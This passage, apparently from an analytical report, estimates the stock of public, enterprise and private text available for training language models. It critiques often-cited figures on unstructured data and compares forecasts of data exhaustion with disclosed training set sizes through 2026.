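| The same text, counting the value of repetition | about 300 trillion |

The 300 trillion tokens already include repetition, so anyone who treats them as distinct text and plans to train on them for four epochs counts repetition twice. The mistake is easy to make. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, for example, gives the same range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock of human-written public text but doesn't mention that the range includes repetition.

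The effective stock can also rise without any new text. Epoch AI's later estimate, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, puts the raw stock at about 500 trillion tokens. Filtering divides this by five, so the distinct good text is still 100 trillion tokens. Repetition then multiplies that by five, so the effective stock is also 500 trillion. Nearly all of the increase from 300 to 500 trillion comes from assuming that repetition multiplies the stock by five instead of about three. The lower multiplier is more plausible for large models, given Chai and Xiong's measurements of how quickly repeated text loses its value.

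Epoch AI's first forecast, in 2022, put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, because it assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from sources such as books and scientific papers. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the estimate rose fivefold after the finding that carefully filtered web text can do better, and training on the same text more than once accounts for the rest of the increase. The fivefold rise would mean about 50 trillion distinct good tokens, half of what the formula gives.

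### What real pipelines keep

The range of 10% to 40% is for text without duplicates, but the 510 trillion figure includes duplicates because the formula counts each address once. The same article on five websites therefore counts five times. Epoch AI describes its 500 trillion figure as "after deduplication", but it seems that only duplicate addresses were removed.

Removing duplicates could halve the amount of text, based on the rates Ai2 reported for Olmo 3 (excluding copies between snapshots) and assuming the removed documents were of average length. Google's index would probably lose less, since a search engine has little use for identical results.

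The assumed range can be checked against the yields of real datasets. Olmo 3's pool covers English. FineWeb2, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues released in 2025, contains about 20 terabytes of text in more than 1,000 other languages, or roughly 5 trillion tokens at four bytes each. HPLT 3.0, which Oepen and colleagues released the same year, has 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, including English. The last column below assumes that 45% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are English.

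| Dataset | Languages | Tokens | Share of Common Crawl's text in those languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pool | English | 8.1 trillion | 14% |
| FineWeb2 | All but English | about 5 trillion | 7% |
| Both together | All | 13 trillion | 10% |
| HPLT 3.0 | Almost 200 | 30 trillion | at most 23% |

HPLT 3.0 also includes pages from the Internet Archive, so its true yield from Common Crawl is below 23%.

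Together, Olmo 3's pool and FineWeb2 keep 10% of Common Crawl's text, the bottom of the assumed range of 10% to 40%. If removing duplicates halves Common Crawl to 65 trillion tokens, they keep 20% of what is left, around the middle of the range. The assumption therefore fits deduplicated text well, but applying it to 510 trillion tokens that still include duplicates probably gives too high an estimate.

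Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web has about 3.9 times as much text as Common Crawl. Multiplying the 13 trillion tokens by 3.9 gives about 50 trillion distinct good tokens. The same calculation for HPLT 3.0 gives almost 120 trillion, which is too high because HPLT 3.0 also includes pages from the Internet Archive. A range of 50 to 100 trillion is therefore preferable to the single figure of 100 trillion.

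Non-English text seems to survive filtering about half as often as English text, though the two datasets use different rules. Spam is part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.95% of tokens in the Chinese part of HPLT were polluted, far less than in Common Crawl's raw Chinese text, so HPLT's builders must have discarded a lot of polluted text. The polluted share of the raw text varies so much from year to year that the share of text that survives filtering in one year may not hold in the next.

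### Does Common Crawl resemble the indexed web?

The estimate of 7,000 bytes per page and the scaling up of the pipelines' yields both assume that Common Crawl's pages are typical of those in Google's index. Villalobos and colleagues consider this reasonable because Common Crawl aims for a representative sample and finds pages much as a search engine does.

*Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett* (Durrett, 2025), an expert presentation for the government in the Google case, notes that Common Crawl captured about 27 billion pages in 2024, while Google crawls billions a day (the public version redacts the exact number). Both counts include repeat visits, so they don't show how many more pages Google has. They do suggest that Google can go much deeper into large sites, where Common Crawl limits the number of pages it takes.

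Google also selects which pages it keeps. In the trial, Nayak said a bigger index isn't necessarily better "because you might fill it with junk". So the average page in Google's index is probably better than the average page in Common Crawl, and more of the index's text may be usable than the pipelines suggest.

Indexed pages are probably longer too. About 42% of Common Crawl's captures have almost no main text, and Google has little reason to index such pages. If it left all of them out, the average would rise from 7,000 to about 12,000 bytes. But the 7,000 bytes, equivalent to 1,750 tokens, probably include menus and cookie notices. Li and colleagues' extractor found only about 1,200 tokens a page. Together, these two corrections would raise the estimate by less than a fifth.

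Common Crawl also misses some of the text in long documents because its crawler cuts off large files. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) found that the old 1 MiB limit affected 23% of PDFs, which held 63% of all PDF tokens. But this hardly changes the total, because the largest open collection of PDF text that the paper mentions has about 4.3 trillion tokens, or 3% of the estimate for Common Crawl.

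### How fast the stock grows

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of text grows by 0% to 10% a year. The amount of text on the average page has been rising by 2% to 4% a year, and the number of internet users has grown at about the same rate. Internet traffic grew much faster, by 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching rather than writing.

The number of pages is harder to track. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite earlier studies that estimated about 200 million web pages in 1997 and 11.5 billion in 2005. Their own estimates for 2006 to 2015 show no steady growth. One possible reason is that old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year. If so, a developer who keeps old crawls still gains text every year, even though the index stays the same size.

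Google may also limit the size of its index to save money. Nayak's testimony fits this explanation. He confirmed that the number of documents had fallen for a time, and said that Google could improve the index by removing junk while holding its size constant. If Google does limit the index, its size is weak evidence of how fast the web is growing.

Epoch AI later estimated that the amount of public text grows by about 7% a year, enough to add 50% by the end of the decade. The estimate is based on growth in the number of internet users and assumes that each person keeps writing as much as before.

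Growth estimates based on page counts include pages written by AI, so they overstate how fast the stock of human writing is growing. In samples from early 2026, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about 9% of .com pages, compared with about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

### Why the page count matters most

The number of pages in Google's index accounts for most of the uncertainty in the effective stock. When independent log-normal inputs are multiplied, their variances add up on a log scale. Each input's contribution is proportional to the square of the logarithm of its high end divided by its low end. Applying this to the published ranges, and treating them all as 95% intervals, gives:

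| Input | Range | High end ÷ low end | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 100 to 1,200 billion | 12 | 63% |
| Share good enough to use | 10% to 40% | 4 | 19% |
| Value of repetition | 2 to 5 times | 2.5 | 8.5% |
| Bytes per token | 2 to 5 | 2.5 | 8.5% |
| Text per page | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes | 1.3 | 1% |

Growth matters much less over the next few years. After five years, a stock growing by 10% a year would be only 1.6 times as large as one that didn't grow.

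With the other inputs at their central values, moving the page count from the bottom of its range to the top raises the estimate of distinct good text from about 40 trillion to 490 trillion tokens. Raising the usable share from 10% to 40% increases the estimate from 51 trillion to 204 trillion. Google could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing its page count. If the figure of 400 billion documents mentioned in court is right, the formula gives about 140 trillion distinct good tokens, or about 70 trillion at the yield of Olmo 3's pool and FineWeb2.

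More research can't settle the usable share in the same way, because it depends on how strictly a developer filters.

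## What organisations hold: unstructured enterprise data and other private text

Companies, closed platforms and private inboxes together probably hold more text than the public web. But a typical company holds very little compared with a modern training set, and most owners have good reasons not to share their text. Three often-cited statistics are that 80% to 90% of company data is unstructured, that most of it is never analysed, and that only 1% has reached AI models. These are little help in estimating how many tokens exist, because they are based on byte counts or opinions, and most come from firms with something to sell.

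### Where the 80% and the 90% come from

*Unstructured data* means records that are not organised into the rows and columns of a database, such as emails, contracts, recordings and scans.

The 80% figure goes back at least to November 1998, when two analysts at the investment bank Merrill Lynch wrote about enterprise portals, software that lets employees search their company's records. IDM's *The genesis of the EIP* recounts their prediction that portals could become as big an investment opportunity as the business-planning software of the day. On unstructured data, they wrote that "some estimates run as high as 80%", but it is unclear whose estimates these were.

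Mancini, who used to run the content management industry association AIIM, describes searching for the original in *Deconstructing a Content Management Urban Legend*. Mancini found only a reference to a 1998 report by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand. AIIM's archive had no copy of the report, and nobody claimed the free membership Mancini offered for one. Mancini later asked 500 senior executives to guess what share of their organisation's information was unstructured, and the average guess was 63%.

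Other surveys gave even lower figures. TDWI's *Unstructured Data* (2007) reports that data professionals classed 31% of their organisations' data as unstructured, 22% as semi-structured and 47% as structured. TDWI's research manager pointed out that the respondents work mostly with databases, which probably biased their answers.

The 90% figure comes from a 2023 report by Muscolino, Machado and colleagues. *What Every Executive Needs to Know About Unstructured Data?* estimated that organisations generated 57,280 exabytes of unstructured data in 2022, 90% of all the data they generated. (An exabyte is a million terabytes.) The analysts work for IDC, a market research firm, and Box, which sells software for managing such data, sponsored the report.

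These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they may measure different things. IDC estimated volume, so an hour of video counts for far more than a year of invoices. The executives and data professionals were guessing at shares of "information", which they could have understood as bytes, files or importance. Any of the figures could be roughly right for what it measures, but none gives the share that is text.

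### How much goes unanalysed

The claim that companies never analyse most of their data rests largely on four studies, each paid for by a company that sells storage or data management.

The most extreme figure comes from *The Digital Universe in 2020*, which Gantz and Reinsel (2012) produced for IDC and the storage maker EMC. Veritas (2016), which sells data management, commissioned a survey of about 2,550 people in 22 countries, according to IDM's *Report shines a light on dark data*. The disk maker Seagate (2020) had IDC survey 1,500 business leaders, and Muscolino and colleagues surveyed over 400 decision makers for Box.

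| Study | Total it starts from | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gantz and Reinsel, 2012 | All digital data in the world | 0.5% analysed |
| Veritas, 2016 | Data that organisations store | 52% of unknown value, 33% useless |
| Seagate, 2020 | Data that organisations could collect | 32% used |
| Muscolino and colleagues, 2023 | Organisations' unstructured data | about half analysed |

The 0.5% has little to do with company archives, because Gantz and Reinsel counted everything that anyone created, copied or watched in a year. That included digital television, security footage and unrecorded phone calls. Consumers created and consumed 68% of it. The report is inconsistent about how much data is labelled. One passage puts it at 3% of all data, and another at 3% of the potentially useful data, which would be 0.7% of the total.

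Seagate's headline figure, that 68% of available data goes unused, comes from an IDC survey described in *Rethink Data* (2020). Respondents estimated that their organisations collected 56% of the data they could have and used 57% of what they collected, so they used about 32% of the available data (56% × 57%). Most of the "unused" data was therefore never collected or stored.

Veritas used a different measure. It classed 52% of data as "dark", meaning that the organisation doesn't know what the data is worth, though someone may have analysed it.

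The figures also change as people repeat them. *Why unstructured data poses a challenge for AI adoption*, by Marotte, a president at Box, cites IDC for the claim that 90% of unstructured data is never analysed. But the IDC report that Box sponsored puts the analysed share at about half. Marotte may have used an older figure, or confused the unanalysed share with the share of all data that is unstructured, which is 90%.

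The most relevant estimate is about half, but it reflects only what managers believe. It also doesn't measure how much text is used for training, because a company can analyse ten years of customer complaints without using any of them to train a language model.

### The 1% claim

The claim that less than 1% of enterprise data has reached AI models comes from Darío Gil, IBM's research director, who gave the estimate at the company's Think conference in 2024. He also said that nearly all public data had reached them. IBM Research's *The future of AI is open* (2024) reports the estimate without a method. Gil was presenting InstructLab, a tool for adding a company's own data to a model, and urging companies to build models they control. The claim about public data is wrong or at least badly exaggerated, since the indexed web has about four times as much text as Common Crawl, and most pipelines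 discard most of Common Crawl.

The meaning of the 1% has also shifted. In an article carried by The Information, it is the share of a company's data that gets into the model the company uses. A year later, IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna said that "99% of all enterprise data has been untouched by AI" and argued that companies therefore need smaller, specialised models (ITPro, 2025). In IBM's own account of the conference, *The boldest ideas from the Think stage*, McConnon, Nicoud and Brodsky (2025) repeat Krishna's claim and then say that less than 1% of enterprise data "fuels" large language models. These claims differ because AI can touch a contract, by searching it to answer a question, without any model being trained on it.

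Measured in bytes, the "less than 1%" claim is true but gives almost no information. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens take up about 132 terabytes at four bytes each. IDC's figure for the unstructured data that organisations generated in 2022 alone is more than 400 million times as large. The claim would still be true if developers had trained on every document that companies own, because documents make up so little of the data.

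### From petabytes to tokens

Almost none of the 57,280 exabytes can be writing. If it were all text, at four bytes per token, it would come to 14 billion trillion tokens, or 28 million times the raw text on the indexed web, and organisations would have produced more than a trillion words for every person on Earth in one year.

Veritas' *Data Genomics Index* (2016) is better evidence than the surveys because it counts stored files. Veritas analysed records of tens of billions of files in its customers' storage in 2015. Images, compressed archives, software developers' files, video and backups took up 46% of the space. Documents took up 8.5%, and plain text files 3.5%.

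The average petabyte (1,000 terabytes) held 2.312 billion files, of which 7.39%, or 171 million, were documents of about half a megabyte each. A thousand words take up only about 6,000 bytes, so most of a typical document file must be pictures, fonts and formatting.

Suppose a company with 10,000 employees has one petabyte of files and ten years of email. The company size, document length and number of emails used below are assumptions. The figure of 50 words per email comes from Villalobos and colleagues, and the share of needless copies comes from Muscolino and colleagues.

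| Step | Assumption | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 171 million, with 1,000 words each | 214 billion |
| Email | 20 a day per employee, 50 words each, 250 days a year | 31 billion |
| Both together | | 245 billion |
| Without needless copies | 22% are copies | 191 billion |
| Good enough for training | One fifth, as for web text | 38 billion |

Converting the whole petabyte at four bytes per token would give 250 trillion tokens, about a thousand times the 245 billion in the table. The words in the documents take up roughly one terabyte, or 0.1% of the store, so a developer who trained on all of them would still leave 99.9% of the company's data, by size, unused.

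The 38 billion is a rough estimate. It implies 17,000 documents per employee, but someone who wrote one every working day for ten years would have only 2,500. Most of the files must therefore be drafts, copies, forms and documents from outside, so the 22% duplication rate is probably too low. Counting only 2,500 documents per employee cuts the estimate to about 10 billion. Changing only the average document length, from 1,000 words to 5,000, raises it to about 170 billion.

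The example leaves out plain text files, which show how misleading byte counts can be. The same petabyte would have 135 million of them, averaging 256 kilobytes. If people had written them, they would average about 43,000 words, the length of a short novel, so most of the volume is presumably machine logs and exported data. At four bytes per token, these files would add 8.7 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as all the documents and email.

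A training run of 1e27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens under the compute-optimal rule. To supply that many, a developer would need the complete archives of about 1,500 such companies, each holding 38 billion tokens. If the world has 500 million office workers (another assumption) who write email at the rate above, they produce about 1.6 quadrillion tokens in ten years, three times the raw text on the indexed web. This text would be hard to obtain because it belongs to a huge number of separate owners.

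### Closed platforms, messages and email

Some private text is much more concentrated. Villalobos and colleagues estimate about a quadrillion tokens each for closed platforms and messaging apps, using figures from only a few companies.

The estimate for the platforms starts from 100 trillion tokens on Facebook, 17 trillion on Twitter and 8 trillion on Instagram. Scaling up from these, and from Reddit as a check, gives totals with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. The three closed platforms account for only 125 trillion of those tokens, and the rest is extrapolated.

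The Reddit check contains an error. Multiplying the published numbers of posts and comments by their average lengths gives about 5 billion tokens a year, but the paper gives 75 billion. If the smaller number is right, the mean falls from 760 trillion to about 370 trillion tokens.

For messages, the paper starts from the 100 billion sent per day on Meta's apps in 2020. A sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words, which the paper converts to 4.5 tokens, giving 165 trillion tokens a year and over a quadrillion in total. But the paper multiplies by 0.8 words per token when it should divide, which would give about 7.1 tokens per message. Correcting this raises the yearly amount to about 260 trillion tokens and the total by more than half.

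Email could be larger than either. People receive over 300 billion emails a day, and Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% are unique, with about 50 words each. This gives 625 trillion tokens. The paper compares this with its estimates for the platforms, but the email figure covers a single year and the platform figure covers about a decade. Ten years of email at that rate would come to some 6 quadrillion tokens, if all of it were kept. The 10% is a guess, so the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

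Villalobos and colleagues discount all this text for three reasons. Training on it would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected that use, and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are probably of much lower quality than web pages. The text is also split among competing companies, so no single training run could use it all. They calculate that even if all of it were counted, adding the platforms and messages to the indexed web would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

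Fragmentation is less of an obstacle for Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and the messaging apps in the estimate. Quality and privacy matter more for its data. A seven-token message such as "running late, see you at the station" teaches a model almost nothing about the world, and a quadrillion tokens of such messages could be less useful for training than a few trillion tokens of good articles. Messages that contain something unusual are often the ones their senders would least want a model to learn.

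### Uses that leave the shared supply unchanged

A company can benefit greatly from using AI on its records without adding any text to what is available for training general models.

The most common way is *retrieval*. Software splits the company's documents into passages and stores a list of numbers for each, calculated so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When an employee asks how much a hotel may cost, the software finds the passages in the travel policy that are closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. VentureBeat's *IBM CEO praises real open source for enterprise gen AI* (2024) describes this as giving a model company information it was never trained on. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the software has to supply the passages again the next time someone asks.

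*Fine-tuning for one customer* changes the model's parameters, but only in that customer's copy. The developer continues training an existing model on the company's text. In IBM Research's example, a model that translates the old language COBOL into Java had needed 14 rounds of fine-tuning over nine months. With InstructLab, the team got better results from one round in a week, though this is IBM's account of its own product. The customer keeps the improved copy, which was the point of Gil's advice to build "a foundation model that you own and control".

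Private data also doesn't guarantee a better model. Opus Research's *InstructLab and RAG* (2024) notes that Bloomberg's own financial language model was less effective than OpenAI's general GPT-3.5. This is an analyst's passing remark about models that are now several years old, but it suggests that a general model's much larger training set can outweigh the advantage of specialised text.

If IBM's customers connected every document they own to one of these systems, Krishna's 99% could fall to zero, but the supply of text for training the next general model would not change.

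### Training shared models on customers' text

Text adds to the general supply when a developer uses it to train a model that other people will also use. Customers are wary of this, and Muscolino and colleagues report that software providers tried to reassure them in 2023 by, among other steps, promising not to train language models on customer data without explicit approval.

In a more recent example, DeepSeek (2026) says in its technical documentation for V4 that its team writes or collects questions and answers for the later stages of training, and that a small portion may be based on what users typed. It says it first encrypts this text and removes identifying details. For pretraining, which uses nearly all the tokens, DeepSeek says it doesn't need personal information and doesn't deliberately collect it, although public pages may include some.

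DeepSeek thus uses small amounts of user text as a source of realistic questions, and this hardly affects the number of pretraining tokens. The text may still be valuable, because a user's prompt records what somebody wanted to know, which web pages often leave out.

### Licensed text, scanned books and paid experts

Developers can also pay for text. According to DeepSeek's documentation, V4's pretraining data included proprietary datasets licensed from third parties as well as public pages. DeepSeek doesn't disclose there how many of the 33 trillion tokens came from these datasets or what the datasets cost. It is also unclear how much text publishers' deals with AI companies cover.

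*A Stargate for Data* (Will DePue, 2026), an essay calling for a huge project to collect training data, gives Anthropic's book scanning as an example of a developer making a dataset from scratch. Paper books are one of the few large stores of edited prose that crawlers can't reach. The ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* also favours lawfully acquired copies over pirated ones.

DePue wants developers to buy private datasets, or even whole companies, for their records. DePue also suggests running some companies at a loss just for the data, and persuading others to stop deleting old files that no one has yet offered to buy. These proposals don't show that such a market exists yet.

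DePue estimates that AI developers pay outside suppliers roughly $7 billion a year for commissioned data, not counting what they spend on their own collection, and expects the total to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. One supplier, Mercor, is rumoured to have $2 billion in revenue and a few million experts under contract.

That forecast is much less certain than the current figure. It requires a fourteenfold increase, or nearly doubling every year for four years. DePue argues that data and compute matter about equally, so spending on them should become comparable. But prices depend on scarcity as well as importance, and developers could find cheaper ways to get the same improvement. Elsewhere in the essay, DePue calls a tenfold increase "quite reasonable", which would be about $70 billion.

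Even $7 billion buys few tokens. If all of it went to experts paid $50 an hour who typed 40 words a minute without a break, they would write 336 billion words a year, or about 420 billion tokens. This is under 1% of the 58 trillion needed for a training run of 1e27 FLOP, and experts would produce much less if they took time to think. Villalobos and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting with a workforce instead of a budget. Ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

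So developers buy expert work for its content. According to DePue, demand is shifting from simple labelling to difficult tasks with checkable results, practice environments for AI agents and examples of unusual professional work. A few thousand well-chosen tasks may improve a model's accounting more than another trillion web tokens would, but they do little to relieve a shortage of pretraining text.

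### What keeps private text private

Confidentiality was the most common obstacle to adopting generative AI in the survey by Muscolino and colleagues. Of the respondents, 49% said they worried about releasing their organisation's proprietary content into AI providers' models, and 47% said it was unclear who held the rights to the content that models train on.

Companies also often lack the right to sell their text, because emails, medical notes and support chats contain information about customers, patients and employees that privacy law protects. Companies already struggle to follow these laws in their ordinary work. In one survey, 51% of respondents admitted breaking data regulations within the past year. Selling the same files to an AI developer would add to the risk of a violation.

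Finding the files is another obstacle. Half of the respondents said their unstructured data was mostly or completely siloed, meaning it sat in separate systems that don't share it. The typical employee uses 37 software tools, and employees pass 53% of unstructured data directly to each other by email, chat, memory stick and similar means. Box sells a single system to replace all this, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but most office workers will recognise the description.

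Poor records make it harder for organisations to give permission to use their text. Veritas found that 1.6% of files, holding 5.1% of the data, had no identifiable owner, often because the person had left or changed jobs. About 41% of the data in its customers' storage had not been modified for at least three years. Old reports can still be useful for training, but a company that no longer knows who wrote a report, or which client it was for, can't easily tell whether it may sell that report.

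A buyer could solve some of these problems by paying to combine systems and remove names, and language models can do much of the sorting. A higher price doesn't remove the competitive risk, because a manufacturer that sells its process notes to an AI developer may be giving that knowledge to every rival that uses the model.

### Is private knowledge the binding limit?

DePue thinks that missing knowledge will soon limit AI more than a lack of computing power will. In this view, the public web was a one-time supply of text, and it is running out at about 300 trillion useful tokens, a number that already includes repetition. DePue also thinks current training methods would be enough to automate most office work if developers had the right data. Models are good at software because so much code is public, and DePue expects they would be about as good at accounting, medicine and law if the same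 amount of material existed for those fields.

DePue argues that better learning methods wouldn't remove this limit, because no method can learn a fact that is missing from the data. For example, an insurer's staff may know that a certain kind of claim needs a phone call before approval, even though this isn't written in any manual. DePue also expects such details to become more valuable as models improve. A dataset that takes a system from 99% of a job to all of it may be worth far more than one that takes it from 50% to 51%, because only the first lets the employer do the job without a person.

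The argument is strongest on missing facts. A model can work out some unwritten procedures by reasoning, but an arbitrary local custom has to come from someone who knows it. The comparison with software is less convincing. Software has plenty of public code, and a computer can also run a program and check the result within seconds, whereas a tax position or a treatment may take years to prove wrong. More records would help with accounting and medicine but might not make them as easy to learn as programming. DePue also credits targeted data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, but gives no figures to separate its effect from other causes.

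A reader objected in a comment on the essay that if rare knowledge is becoming more valuable, its owners have more reason to keep it to themselves. The commenter expects most large companies to insist on zero data retention, where the AI provider deletes their text after processing it, and to change supplier at any hint of a workaround. The commenter also says that many publishers who sold training rights in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they value the text more highly.

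Both claims can be right because they concern different owners. A bank's trading records are worth most while competitors lack them, so the bank will probably refuse to sell at any price a developer would pay. A bankrupt company, a university archive or a business leaving a market loses much less by selling. Developers can also hire a company's former employees, who know its unwritten procedures and can turn them into training tasks. Confidentiality agreements cover particular secrets, but they can hardly stop an accountant from explaining how accounting is done. The rapid growth in spending on experts suggests that developers find this easier than buying archives.

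Another reader suggests simulating physical or biological systems to produce new data. This could supply measurements that no archive holds, but only for systems that scientists already understand well enough to simulate. The reader says recent AI progress on an open problem about unit distances drew on a large published literature, whereas the data for predicting what happens inside a cell are sparse.

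The first commenter proposes a model that keeps learning after its developer delivers it. It would learn the insurer's customs while working inside the insurer's systems, and pass nothing back to the developer. If developers can build such models, AI could use private knowledge that never enters the common supply of training text, and each company would have to teach its own copy.

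## When data could limit scaling, and how the forecasts have fared

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier training run will need all the usable public text by about 2029. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast put the date at 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The largest training set any developer has disclosed is about a tenth the size of the usable public text. Models have kept improving anyway, partly because developers now use more of their compute on training that needs little human text.

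### How the forecast works

Villalobos and colleagues compared the size of the largest training set with the effective stock of public text, which already includes the value of training on the same text more than once. They consider text to have run out when a single training run would use the whole stock. Every developer could still train on that text, but training sets couldn't keep growing as before.

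They projected that growth in two ways. One extends the historical trend, in which training sets for notable language models grew 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from compute. Training costs 6 × parameters × tokens, and a compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. With compute C and D tokens, C = 6 × (D/20) × D, which gives:

D = √(20C/6)

| Training compute | Compute-optimal parameters | Tokens needed |
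|---|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5e28 FLOP | 20 trillion | 408 trillion |
| 1e29 FLOP | 29 trillion | 577 trillion |

The first row shows a training run about the size of xAI's Grok 4, the largest in Epoch AI's records. The last row shows the size that Epoch AI expects by 2030.

The two projections agree until around 2030. After that, the one based on compute slows because chips, electricity and money limit the size of training runs. Villalobos and colleagues gave each projection equal weight. For example, if the historical projection gave a 30% chance that training sets would pass some size by a certain year, and the compute projection gave 20%, the combined forecast would be 25%.

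The median forecast is that the largest training set will match the stock of text in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens and 5e28 FLOP. A simpler calculation gives almost the same date. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and growth of 2.4 times a year from there would reach 400 trillion in January 2028.

The date when data could limit scaling is less uncertain than the amount of text available. The estimate of the stock ranges from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, but if data use grows 2.4-fold a year, the largest stock in that range would last only 2.6 years longer than the smallest.

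### Overtraining and undertraining

The forecast assumes compute-optimal training, but many developers use more text than that. With k times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute takes √k times as many tokens:

D = √(20kC/6)

Fivefold overtraining needs 2.2 times as much text as compute-optimal training. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would bring forward the date when data could limit scaling to 2027, at about 6e27 FLOP of training compute.

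Villalobos and colleagues also modelled how much overtraining would earn a developer the most money, since a smaller model costs less to run. They found that overtraining by up to 100 times could make sense, depending on how strongly customers respond to better models. That would need ten times as much text and would have used up the stock in 2025.

Developers can't have overtrained frontier models 100-fold, because a dense model with Grok 4's compute would then have needed about 408 trillion tokens, more than the whole estimated stock. Meta overtrained Llama 3 8B by nearly 100 times but the larger Llama 3 70B by only about 10. Overtraining a model near the frontier is very expensive, so developers do less of it.

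Once text runs out, developers can still make models larger while keeping the training set the same size. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this *undertraining* could match the gains from up to 100 times more compute under compute-optimal scaling before it levels off. In the Chinchilla formula, a larger model reduces the loss from limited model size, A/N^α, but not the loss from limited data, B/D^β.

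The factor of 100 is probably too high. The calculation treats all 300 trillion tokens as new text, but some are repeats. Larger models overfit repeated text sooner, so some of the gain from extra parameters would be lost.

### Why the 2022 forecast was too early

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues originally forecast that high-quality text would run out much sooner. Their 2022 paper, *Will we run out of ML data?*, gave median dates of mid-2024 based on the historical trend and early 2024 based on compute. For low-quality text, the medians were 2032 and 2040, respectively. Some of the team also gave a combined estimate, in a poll, of a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

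The 2022 forecast was roughly right about how much text developers would use by 2024, but wrong about how much good text there was. It put the high-quality stock at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than that in April 2024, close to the median date. A year later, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, well beyond the 21 trillion at the top of the forecast's range. (The comparison with Qwen3 is looser, because the 2022 estimate was for English.)

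The 2024 version's estimate of the stock was about 30 times as large because it counted filtered web pages and repeated use of the same text. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, the larger stock lasts 3.9 years longer, which accounts for the move from 2024 to 2028. The 2024 version also raised the estimate of demand growth to that rate from 1.7-fold a year, or a doubling every 15.8 months, in the 2022 version.

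An error in the definition of usable text moved the earlier forecast's date by four years. The 2024 forecast could also change, because it depends on uncertain judgements about quality and repetition.

### Training sets since 2024

The table compares disclosed training sets with the forecast's 2.4-fold trend, starting from Llama 3. Figures up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's database. Most later figures come from developers' publications: *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, Microsoft AI (2026) for MAI-Thinking-1, NVIDIA (2026) for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the technical reports for Beam and DeepSeek-V4. The figure for Nemotron 3 Super comes from a news article, *Open-Source Speed Demon*. Where the table gives only a year, the trend value is for the start of that year.

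| Model | Date | Training tokens | 2.4-fold trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 22 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 45 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 48 trillion |
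| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 trillion | 75 trillion |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | April 2026 | 20.7 trillion | 86 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 20 trillion | 100 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 25 trillion | over 65 trillion |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 trillion | over 65 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 33 trillion | over 65 trillion |

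The trend describes the largest training sets, so a small one like Trinity Large's isn't evidence against it. The largest disclosed training set grew 2.4-fold in the year to April 2025, and no later model in the table has exceeded Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. The trend puts the largest training set at about 150 trillion tokens by December 2026, four times the disclosed record.

Epoch AI has also published faster growth rates for other samples of models, 2.7-fold a year in *AI in 2030* and 3.7-fold a year in its database. If the largest training set had grown 3.7-fold a year since Llama 3, it would now have nearly 470 trillion tokens, so the disclosed figures are even further below that trend.

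Developers have put much of their extra compute into larger models instead. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, compared with 120 billion for Nemotron 3 Super, but it trained on 5 trillion fewer tokens. Moonshot AI went from 1 trillion parameters in K2 to 2.8 trillion in K3, according to its *Kimi K3* (2026). DeepSeek's V4 has about 2.4 times as many parameters as V3, but it also trained on 2.2 times as many tokens.

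Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, is meant to count only unique data points, but developers' token counts usually include repeats. For example, Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. With K2's original 15.5 trillion, the total is roughly 30 trillion tokens, but some of the text in the second run was probably the same as in the first.

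Many of the totals also include text written by models, and developers often don't disclose how much. Tramel (2026) tracks the synthetic share for open-weight models and lists it as undisclosed for Grok-1 and still to be determined for DBRX. By contrast, Microsoft AI says all 30 trillion tokens used to train MAI-Thinking-1 came from human-generated public and licensed data. Unless many of those tokens are repeats, one company has already found the equivalent of 30% to 60% of the 50 to 100 trillion distinct good tokens on the indexed web.

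### What closed developers may be using

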